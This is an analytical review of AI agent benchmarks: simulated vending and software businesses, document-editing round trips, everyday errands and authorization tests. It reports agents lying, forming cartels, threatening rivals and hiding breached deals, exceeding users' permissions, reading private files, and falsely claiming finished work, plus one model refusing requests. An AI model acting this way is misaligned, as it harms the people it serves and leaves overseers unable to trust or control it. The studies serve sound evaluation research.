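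The improvement on unseen tasks suggests that the base model had been missing useful clues. But Pan and colleagues built both halves the same way, with many questions where an agent's first choice was wrong. The student may have learned partly to distrust whichever option looked more tempting, which would raise its score on this test but could worsen its choices in ordinary work, where the tempting option is often right.

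The researchers then checked whether the student's choices could help an agent running the original Qwen model complete whole tasks. They used 41 tasks that the student hadn't trained on, which had 98 known forks in total. Before each attempt, they gave the agent notes on which direction to take and which to avoid at each fork.

| Notes given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
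| Directions chosen by the student | 33.7% |
| The correct direction at every fork | 39.0% |

The student had chosen the correct direction at 77 of the 98 forks. Its advice more than doubled the agent's success rate, but the notes contained more than a choice of direction. They came from earlier runs on exactly the same tasks, so they identified in advance which decisions would matter. One described the test assertion the agent needed to replace. The notes also included instructions to run tests, check the results and fix any failures before submitting.

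Pan and colleagues report no comparison with an agent given the same instructions but randomly chosen directions, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gain came from better choices. On a new task, the agent would also have to recognise for itself when it had reached a point where it should choose between directions, because it would have no list of those points.

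## Running a company or a shop

Every choice in running a business draws on the same pool of money, so each one limits later choices. Taste-Bench tests one decision at a time, so it can't show whether a model could keep a plan going for months. Researchers have studied that ability with simulated businesses and a few small real shops. The best agents now make money in simulation, but they still go bankrupt in some runs. In the latest results from the most elaborate simulation, a simple program with no language model beat all of them.

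### The first Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests how well agents can run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for suppliers with a search engine, orders by email and manages its stock. A second agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine, changing prices and collecting cash. Each job is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them all for months without losing track.

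GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the suppliers' replies. Software calculated the customers' purchases from price elasticity, a measure of how strongly demand reacts to price. If a drink has an elasticity of −1.5, pricing it 20% above its reference price reduces sales by 30%. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

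| Player | Runs | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

The human score comes from one person who had no experience of the task and played for five hours. That person reached day 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted around 120 days on average. Sonnet still earned more per day, roughly $14 compared with $5, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs.

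In its best run, Sonnet kept track of its stock and daily sales, and noticed that it sold more at weekends. But when the machine ran low, it ordered new goods instead of using what it already had in storage. This mistake tied up cash, and its score only partly reflects it because the unsold goods still counted towards its net worth.

The shortest run went wrong because Sonnet thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't, and told the second agent to stock goods that weren't there. Waiting for the delivery would have solved the problem. Instead, Sonnet took the resulting errors for a system failure, wrote urgent emails to executives who didn't exist, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

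Every model had runs that derailed, and most never recovered. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history (a token is a word or part of one), though they could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the moment when this memory filled up, so forgetting may not explain them. Sonnet went wrong by treating a false belief as settled and basing every later decision on it.

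### Scores on Vending-Bench 2

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to Vending-Bench, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's cash at the end, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 5 set the record, $11,182, in July 2026. TechFeed reports that figure as the model's average when running the vending machine alone, while TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links it to a version where agents compete. Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700.

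Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Opus 5 earned around 18% of that. The $63,000 figure does not come from a person playing. The one person who played the first version made a profit of only $344. Agents may therefore be far below the best possible play and still do better than most beginners.

Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. When it competed with other agents for customers who nearly always chose the cheapest option, it set its Coke price well above its rivals' prices and didn't lower it even after sales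 stopped.

Opus 4.8 also mostly avoided the deceptive bargaining of earlier Claude models, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. More honest bargaining may explain part of the difference in supplier prices, but it doesn't explain the empty machine or the $9,000 membership fee, which resulted from poor decisions given the information the agent had.

Opus 5 made more money, partly through conduct that many owners would reject. Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 5 lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. According to TechFeed, it broke 11 agreements in the competitive version, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 hid one of its breaches from Kimi K3 for a week, but GPT-5.6 Sol still won that round.

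The agents are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so this behaviour isn't clearly a failure to follow orders. But the score includes no penalty for choices that the person who delegated the work might never have approved, whereas a real shop could lose customers or face a lawsuit over them.

A high score could also partly reflect skill at persuading another model, because language models play the suppliers. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. A human supplier might ask for the quote or refuse to deal with that customer again, but a model playing a supplier may simply lower the price.

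### Real shops

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. The agent, called Claudius, managed stock, prices and customer orders for several weeks. It lost money at first because of a bad discount scheme and other errors, according to IntuitionLabs.

Another agent did badly at running a large vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, even though a second agent acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The problems with these purchases were foreseeable. A games console, for example, would use up a large part of the $1,000, and few kiosk customers are likely to buy one.

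By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines, run with six different models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. These figures show that agents could take orders and sell goods, but not that they chose good prices or stock, because an agent could reach the same revenue by selling everything below cost.

Real shops also test how well an agent decides which customer requests to refuse. The simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench reacted to prices and the choice of goods, but they couldn't argue for a discount or ask for a strange product. Higher scores in simulation are therefore only weak evidence that a newer agent would have avoided the problems at the newspaper's kiosk.

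### How the company in CEO-Bench works

*CEO-Bench*, by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) of Princeton University, simulates a software company that is much harder to run than a vending machine. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company, called NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

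The agent makes decisions week by week and can take any number of actions before moving to the next week. It has 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising, product development and customer support. It also negotiates with large business customers and can post on a simulated social network. A database with 19 tables records information such as orders, cancellations and support requests. The agent writes Python programs to analyse the data and carry out its decisions.

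There are 26 customer groups, and each customer has a private budget and quality standard. Ordinary customers accept a subscription only if

C ≤ c and Q ≥ R(C)

where C is the price, c is the most the customer will pay, Q is the quality the customer experiences and R(C) is the quality that customer expects at that price. If several subscriptions qualify, the customer takes the one with the largest Q − R(C). If none still qualifies when the next bill is due, the customer cancels. The agent can see the cancellation but not c, Q or R.

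Customers' satisfaction also changes slowly. Each day it becomes

S(today) = λ × S(yesterday) + (1 − λ) × (Q − R(C))

where λ sets how much of the previous day's feeling remains. If λ were 0.9 and quality fell permanently by 10 points, satisfaction would drop by 1 point on the first day and 5.2 points by the end of the first week. An agent that checked the next morning would see a tenth of the damage. Unhappy customers file more support requests and harm the company's reputation, which later reduces the number of new customers.

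A plan that works early in the run can stop working later. Competitors copy the agent's broad improvements, which raises customers' expectations by at least 20% to 50% of what the agent has accumulated. Improvements for a single customer group are harder to copy. Customers' tastes also drift, and a business cycle affects demand, but the agent gets the economic data late.

Fixed rules determine all of these effects. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reports that the researchers chose them partly because a supplier played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. The rules also make the simulation less realistic. Product quality, for instance, is just a number, so the agent never has to think of a feature that people would want.

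### Two sets of results

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for 14 models. Only three finished their best run with more than the starting $1 million, and only Fable 5 did so more than once. The researchers later reported new results for 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Again only three finished above $1 million, but the amounts were much lower.

| | Best run, June | Best run, later results | Bankrupt in later runs |
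|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not included | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |

GPT-5.5 went from third place to losing nearly all of its starting money. With three runs per model, we can't tell how much of this comes from chance and how much from changes to the test. Either way, the ranking of individual models is unreliable. We can be more confident that most models lose money, because this happens in both sets of results.

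The June score for Fable 5, $47.15 million, partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. In two of the three runs, Fable 5 refused some requests and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. In the other run, Fable 5 refused to continue, which ended the run.

Choosing the best of three runs also makes the agents look more reliable than they are. An agent that makes a profit in a third of its runs would have a profitable best run 70% of the time, since 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70. In the later results, GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If bankrupt runs count as zero, its average is $3.8 million and its median is zero. An investor funding many such companies might accept those odds, but an owner with one company probably wouldn't.

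Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 each avoided bankruptcy in all three runs but still didn't do well. The best result among them was $365,346. Four other models went bankrupt in every run.

### Fable 5's best run

In the later results, Fable 5 began its best run by spending heavily on product development, winning new customers, server capacity and support. By day 30, its cash had fallen from $1 million to about $626,000. Subscription businesses often run down their cash like this while they grow.

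To see why, imagine that it costs $60 to win a customer who then brings in $20 a month after expenses. If the company wins 1,000 customers at the start of each month, its cash changes as follows:

| After month | Change since the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$40,000 |
| 2 | −$60,000 |
| 3 | −$60,000 |
| 4 | −$40,000 |
| 5 | $0 |
| 6 | +$60,000 |

An agent that judged the plan after three months would cancel it just before it began to pay off. But the same early losses would appear if customers were about to leave, so waiting is a good decision only if the agent has some evidence that customers will stay.

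Fable 5 kept testing and revising its plan through the middle of the run, and its cash repeatedly fell and recovered. It spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which are harder for competitors to copy. Its customers were mostly in one group. It had fewer of them than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained early in their best runs, but it kept its customer base into the final week, while GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420.

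On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its remaining cash. If 85% of the customers due to pay stayed, it would finish with about $12.60 million. If only 40% stayed in a given week, it expected to lose about $129,000 that week and planned to switch to a cheaper service with minimal support. The company finished with $12.63 million. The forecast was close, but Fable 5 already had $12.59 million in the bank on day 469, so even a crude forecast would have been close.

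Opus 4.8's best run was very different. It quickly won a larger group of customers, then lost all of them partway through. On day 231, it did a detailed analysis of one week of renewals and found that 85% of about 16,000 customers had left. It separated customers by subscription and by how long they had stayed, and estimated how much money the next week would bring in. But by then it had already built the company on customers who wouldn't stay. It became more passive after the early growth and finished with $2.40 million.

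Opus 4.7 became cautious much earlier. It repeatedly chose to wait, spend less and protect its cash, and its best run ended with only $70,620. This was somewhat short-sighted, since saving money looked sensible each week while the company failed to grow. The ranking was reversed in Vending-Bench 2, where Opus 4.7 made better decisions than Opus 4.8. Willingness to spend helps when a company must invest for months, but it can be expensive when some suppliers are frauds.

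### Four abilities of the better agents

To find abilities associated with success, the researchers measured four in June. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored above the average of the other models on all four, according to The Decoder.

One was finding hidden information. Each advertising channel works better for some customer groups than for others, and the agent has to discover this from past sales. The researchers measured how much of the advertising money for each group went to its best channel. Choosing at random would put 20% there. In the later results, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in a larger share than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller one.

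Every week, the agent also had to predict its cash four weeks ahead. The researchers compared errors from the first four weeks, when most companies were still running, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were again much more accurate than the three weaker models. This matters because an agent that can't predict the effect of its spending will have trouble deciding how much to spend.

The June analysis measured adaptation by how quickly an agent noticed a competitor's move. Speed matters because customers' expectations rise immediately, while a better product may take weeks to develop.

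The measure of planning ahead was the weakest. It counted how often the agents' notes contained if-then scenarios, and in the later results it counted only the word "if". Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the word more often than the weaker models. Some of their notes contained real plans for different outcomes, but an agent can write many such plans without following any.

These comparisons don't establish that the four abilities cause success. The three weaker models in the later analysis went bankrupt in every run, so the comparison shows how very good runs differ from very bad ones, but not much about what the many models in between lacked. GPT-5.5 scored well on all four measures in June but finished with only $33,260 in the later results, so the measures may partly describe runs that happened to go well.

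### Shorter runs and different scaffolds

Planning over a long period does not seem to be the only difficulty, because agents also did poorly in a shorter simulation, where they were told to make as much money as possible in 50 days. In June, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, and in the later results no model did.

The researchers conclude that agents are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. This is plausible but hard to judge from the result alone. Customers pay monthly, so a company can collect at most two payments from each in 50 days, and research projects may not finish in time to help. GPT-5.5's profit in June suggests success was possible, at least in that version. A score for the rule-based program over the same 50 days would have shown how difficult the goal was.

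Competition made a clearer difference. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and weaker competitors generally helped too. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to keep improving the product while customers expect more.

The scaffold also mattered. The researchers built their own because two existing open-source scaffolds didn't manage the agent's memory reliably over 500 days. Theirs clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week and keeps only its instructions and a file of notes, so the agent can continue last week's plan only if it wrote the plan down.

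In June, the researchers also ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, which are programming scaffolds. Both agents acted far less often and earned less. The same happened later with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suspect that the scaffolds' built-in instructions, which are meant for software work, discouraged the agents from managing the company closely, but they couldn't fully inspect either scaffold. A company that gives a business task to its existing coding agent might therefore get worse decisions than the model can make.

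### The program that beat the agents

The rule-based program makes hardly any decisions once it starts. It offers three subscriptions at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for one customer group and $200 a day on general improvements. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It stops all of this spending if its cash falls to $100,000. Support spending rises with the number of customers, and the program adjusts server capacity by at most one level a week to match recent use.

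The program made $15.76 million, although it did no market research, offered no discounts and ignored large business customers. This shows that the company could make a good deal of money without clever analysis or constant changes of plan, so the agents that lost money weren't facing an impossible market.

But the program had important advantages. The researchers gave it the simulator's own table, which the agents never saw, so it always advertised on the most effective channel. They also decided which customer groups and prices it could use. They then tried 24 versions of the program over the full 500 days and reported the best. These runs and the agents' runs all used the same random seed, the number that sets the simulation's random events, so the chosen version may have suited that particular sequence of events.

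An agent had three attempts and remembered nothing from one to the next. It had to discover a good strategy as it went, and its mistakes counted against it, while the researchers discarded the versions in which the program made its mistakes. The comparison therefore shows that someone who already knows a good strategy for this market can do better by writing it into a program than by asking an agent to find one. It doesn't show that simple programs make better business decisions than language models.

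Fable 5 found a similar strategy by itself. It concentrated on one main customer group and directed most of its development money at particular groups, and its best run earned about 80% as much as the program. Researchers could test whether agents have more trouble finding a strategy or sticking to it by giving them the program's rules at the start. If the agents abandoned the rules after a bad month, the problem would be persistence. If they followed the rules and earned about as much as the program, their main difficulty would be finding a good plan.

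Even the program's result is a tiny fraction of the $2.2 billion that the researchers estimate as a rough upper limit. They added up the revenue from serving all 26 customer groups at the highest prices those groups would accept, subtracted the costs and multiplied by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost customers. The calculation assumes the company starts all ten levels of research project on the first day, which would cost $9.2 million, but the company has only $1 million. Because the estimate ignores such cash limits, it may be far higher than any strategy could reach.

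A human score would be a more useful comparison, but the researchers don't give one. A capable founder might beat the program easily or go bankrupt before day 200.

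## Routine office and personal work

Splitting a ledger, choosing a restaurant or tidying an inbox takes much less planning than running a company for 500 days. People delegate this kind of work because it looks easy, and they often don't intend to check every detail. Agents often get the main part right, but they also damage documents as they edit them, overlook things the person cares about and take steps that nobody asked for.

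### Edits that should cancel out

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage builds up when a model edits the same document many times. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code. Experts would need a lot of time to write the correct result of every edit, so the Microsoft researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel each other out.

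One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model first splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order. The final ledger should have the same content as the original, so any difference is an error the model introduced. The researchers call this a round trip. They put each document through ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with each edit starting from the previous one's output.

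For every field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the content of the two versions and ignores harmless changes in form. Ingredients make up 40% of a recipe's score, steps 40% and tips 20%. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. A model that made no edits would also get a perfect score, so the researchers checked that the models attempted them.

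The 19 models tested in an April 2026 paper deleted or corrupted an average of 50% of the content of documents. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 25% on average. Models released since then probably do better, given that GPT-4o lost 85.3% of the content and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, lost 28.5%.

### Sudden failures behind the average

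If a model damaged the same share of the remaining content each time, a loss of 25% over 20 interactions would mean a loss per interaction of

1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 1.4%.

The scores of the three strongest models don't follow that pattern:

| Interactions | Mean score of the three models | Score at a constant 1.4% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| 6 | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 86.6% |
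| 14 | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 75.2% | 75.0% |

Scores fell by about 2.5% per interaction at the start and about 0.4% by the end. Assuming a constant rate of loss therefore underestimates the damage from a few edits and greatly overestimates the damage from many. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 interactions and 58.7% after 100. At a constant rate, its score would have fallen to 21% after 100.

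For the three strongest models, most of the damage came from large individual failures, which the average does not show. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. Such failures caused about 84% of these models' total loss, and all the smaller errors together lowered the score by only about 4 points. Just under half of the models' 20-interaction runs included a critical failure, so someone who delegates a long series of edits faces roughly even odds of serious damage.

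The most likely reason for the slowdown is that some documents and edits are much harder than others. About 37% of runs had a critical failure in the first ten interactions, and of the runs that didn't, only 18% had one in the next ten. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers had to repeat some. A model that handled an edit once could probably handle it again.

### Differences between fields

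Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it keeps at least 98% of the documents' content. Python was the only field in which most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields, more than any other model. In about 80% of the combinations of model and field, the documents lost at least a fifth of their content.

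Models did better with repetitive, highly structured documents, such as records of chess games, than with recipes or fiction. They did worse at splitting, merging or classifying the contents of a whole document than at making local changes. Laban and colleagues point out that models tend to be strongest in fields where developers can check results automatically during training, which fits Greenblatt's explanation for the large software projects. Seeing an agent rebuild a program therefore gives a person little reason to trust it with a ledger.

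The researchers chose every edit, so these results mostly measure how well the models carried out instructions. Models had some choice of method in one experiment, where four OpenAI models with tools could either write a short program to make the changes or write out the new files directly. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of the edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. All four did worse with tools than without, by 6 points on average. A model that writes out a whole file can accidentally change any line, but many of the edits required understanding the text, which a short program couldn't do. The tool setup was also basic, so this is only weak evidence that the models chose the wrong method.

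Weaker models damaged documents mainly by deleting content, while the strongest did so mainly by introducing errors into it. Those errors are probably harder to notice than deletions, because counting the entries in a ledger will reveal a missing entry but not a changed amount.

Damage was also greater when documents were longer or the workspace contained unrelated files. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% in documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing unrelated files from the model's workspace raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Nobody in the test checked a document between edits or went back to an earlier copy, so people who do either should lose less content.

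### Everyday tasks, three times each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on personal errands and small office jobs. The OpenClaw Foundation, which supports the scaffold from the shadow evaluation, built the benchmark with Parsewave, a company that makes training tasks for AI developers. Researchers from Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Berkeley and Columbia also took part. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first among the five scaffolds compared. But it led the next scaffold by only 0.01 percentage points, so there is little sign that the test favoured it.

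The benchmark's 100 tasks are based on common themes in more than 10 million requests from people who had agreed to share them. The agent might have to reply to a clinic, reconcile freight charges or plan a trip. It works in a folder that typically holds 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs. Some of the files are out of date, and some are phishing emails. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Twelve models attempted nearly every combination of task, scaffold and reasoning level three times, for a total of 53,100 runs.

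GPT-6 Astra did best. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, but completed only 48.8% of tasks in all three identical attempts. That is still much better than chance would suggest. If an agent passed each attempt independently with a probability of 60%, it would pass all three only 22% of the time. For Astra's exact rate, the comparison is:

| Result of three attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
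|---|---|---|
| All passed | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Some passed | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| None passed | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra usually passed or failed the same tasks each time, much as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. Retrying therefore helps less than one would expect from the single-attempt score. After a failed first attempt, Astra passed at least one of the next two only 34% of the time, compared with the 86% expected if the attempts had been independent. The person would also have to notice the first failure, and an agent may wrongly report success.

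Some of these failures were minor. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for four people with different diets, a limited budget and little time. A saved web page showed one restaurant as open, but an email showed that it had a private booking that evening. Another restaurant had a reservation in the group's name, but at the more distant of its two branches. Agents resolved these conflicts and chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts. Yet only 152 attempts passed, mostly because the agents didn't name all the files that had settled the choice, which they had been asked to do. Without the criteria on naming sources, Astra's overall pass rate would have been 70.5%.

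The grading wasn't fully consistent either. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When the researchers had it grade the same 40 answers repeatedly, it both passed and failed six of them. Some of Astra's mixed results must therefore come from the grader, and Astra may be somewhat more consistent than measured.

### Missed facts and bad judgements

The agent failed at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts. These failures are a broad category that includes leaking private details, double-booking someone and paying a bill twice. Astra failed at least one safety requirement in 9.4% of its attempts. Of the attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 9.9% still failed a safety requirement.

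The agent can fail this way because it never found an important fact, or because it found the fact but gave it too little weight. It is hard to tell which happened from the final answer alone, as two of the most common failures in the tasks chosen for public release show.

One task required a plan that covered a child's school pick-up between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, with a backup arranged in time. The user was not to take a work call while the pick-up was unresolved. Agents failed this requirement in 79.5% of attempts. An answer that never mentioned the pick-up failed automatically, so many agents may have missed it or not realised that it mattered. But a plan with a late backup also failed, even though the agent had clearly noticed the pick-up. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* therefore overstates the result by reporting that agents failed to take the pick-up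 into account in 79.5% of cases.

In the freight task, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of attempts. An agent could fail this requirement only by recommending something wrong, because making no recommendation about the payment would have met it. This looks more like bad judgement, because the agent was willing to commit money without resolving problems in the records it had to reconcile. If, in a hypothetical case, a $2,000 bill had a 5% chance of being a duplicate, paying it would carry an expected loss of $100, which clearly justifies a check that costs a few cents. Still, an agent that had overlooked the earlier payment might have thought there was no risk.

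Researchers could separate these explanations by reading the trajectories. If an agent never opened the file with the pick-up time, it needs to search better, and a reminder to check the calendar might be enough. If it read the file and scheduled the work call anyway, the reminder would help little. The restaurant task suggests that agents weigh conflicting facts well when those facts bear directly on the question, but they may do worse with obligations that the request doesn't mention.

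The 15.7% figure is not the share of attempts in which agents did something dangerous, because an agent could fail six of the ten most commonly failed safety requirements in the public tasks just by not mentioning something, so these requirements partly measure completeness. The grader may also have been too strict. People who reviewed a sample of its decisions on safety requirements agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails.

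The results may also differ for consumer products. UA.News notes that the researchers didn't test the scaffolds of Muse, Dots or Claude Duet, which many people use for such errands. Average scores varied little between scaffolds, from 42.9% to 45.2%, but some models' scores varied more. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one scaffold and 53.2% in another.

### Doing more than the user allowed

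An agent can also find the right answer but still do something the user never permitted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, expanded 44 documented cases from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and health care.

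They defined the agent's authority separately for each task, in a contract with three parts:

A = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C is a list of results that count as completing the task, and O is a list of actions that fall outside the instruction. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action in O, whether or not it completes the task or causes harm.

In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. This exceeds its authority, because the user had allowed it only to read the forum.

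The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses permission for any action in O.

Zhang's team tested four models in 6,864 runs, using three scaffolds and two reasoning levels. Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM-5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's scaffold. The agent also completed the task in 1,209 of those 1,315 runs, so a person who checked only the result would often have missed the problem.

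Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That claim is too strong for ordinary work, because every task in the test contains something that could tempt or mislead the agent, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious material. But the test counts only the actions on its list of violations, so it could have missed others. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, and the rate could be higher or lower in work that lasts for days.

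### Conditions that raised the rate

The researchers compared how often agents overstepped under different conditions, using matched pairs of tasks to test the effects of harm and the source of the pressure.

| Condition | Rate | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Malicious material | 17.6% |
| No direct harm from the action | 20.8% | Direct harm | 17.9% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
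| No question to the user before finishing | 21.6% | At least one question | 14.0% |

With all four models, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than when they encountered malicious material, and the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ordinary pressure was a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, or a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden one. The malicious material either ordered the agent to do something forbidden or contained a forged approval. This difference may be because developers trained models more to recognise attacks than to notice the limits of an innocent request.

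On average, more reasoning made almost no difference, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped much less often, but this doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, since agents may have asked more often in runs where they were already being careful. In 214 of the 313 runs with both an overstep and a question, the agent asked only after it had overstepped. The simulated user replied every time and never approved a forbidden action. A real person might answer hours later, or approve a request without reading it properly.

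Oversteps, like the failures in ShellBench, seem to be concentrated in particular tasks. Zhang's team ran 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, scaffold and reasoning level. Agents finished within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs and in all three runs of a task 63.6% of the time. The second figure would have been about 43% if the runs were independent. Developers could therefore find many risky tasks with a few trial runs, then require the user's approval for the actions involved.

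### Whether the agents had good reasons

Zhang and colleagues didn't grade the reasons that agents gave for their actions, but these can be partly judged from the tasks and the agents' behaviour. Some oversteps were understandable. Several tasks contain instructions with two plausible readings, and a human assistant could also choose the wrong one. In another task, the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human grader thought the extra details went beyond the request, but the AI grader didn't. Many users would probably have been happy to include them.

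Other choices are much harder to defend. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running processes and searched folders outside the workspace. It read a private finance file there and continued until it ran out of steps. Looking for the figure was sensible, but the agent could have asked where to find it.

An agent that weighed the benefit of an extra step against its risks should overstep much less often when the step could expose private data or lose money than when it would be harmless. The rate was only 3 percentage points lower in the riskier tasks, a difference that could be chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear reduction, from 24.4% to 17.9%. The other three models either gave the consequences little weight or didn't recognise them. So when an overstep was harmless, we can't assume that the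 agent had judged it to be safe.

Convenience seems to explain at least some of this behaviour. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 25,207 runs by 13 models on tasks that offered both a useful but forbidden action and a permitted way to finish. It found that agents can exceed their authority without any attacker, just because more access looks useful. The models ranged from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones. Usefulness might justify exceeding an instruction in an emergency when the user can't be reached, but it is a poor reason when the agent can finish the job without the extra access.

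## What agents say about their own work

When an agent works alone for hours, the person who delegated the task may see little besides its final report. An error in that report can make the agent look more autonomous than it was. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Claude Code to go through and fix 80 files. The agent reported that it had done all 80 but had opened only 11, so anyone who believed the report would have overestimated its work and left 69 files unchecked.

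In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with Codex, which sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. Neither example shows how common such claims are, but they were common in the AI-written science papers from the Carnegie Mellon study.

### Greenblatt's account of overselling

Ryan Greenblatt's agents did months of software work in early 2026. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research that April, he reports that they oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that were hard to check automatically. By "misaligned" he means that the agents don't really try to do what people ask of them. His account is mainly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

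In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job while it works on another. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions, but it did only part of the removal and again didn't say so.

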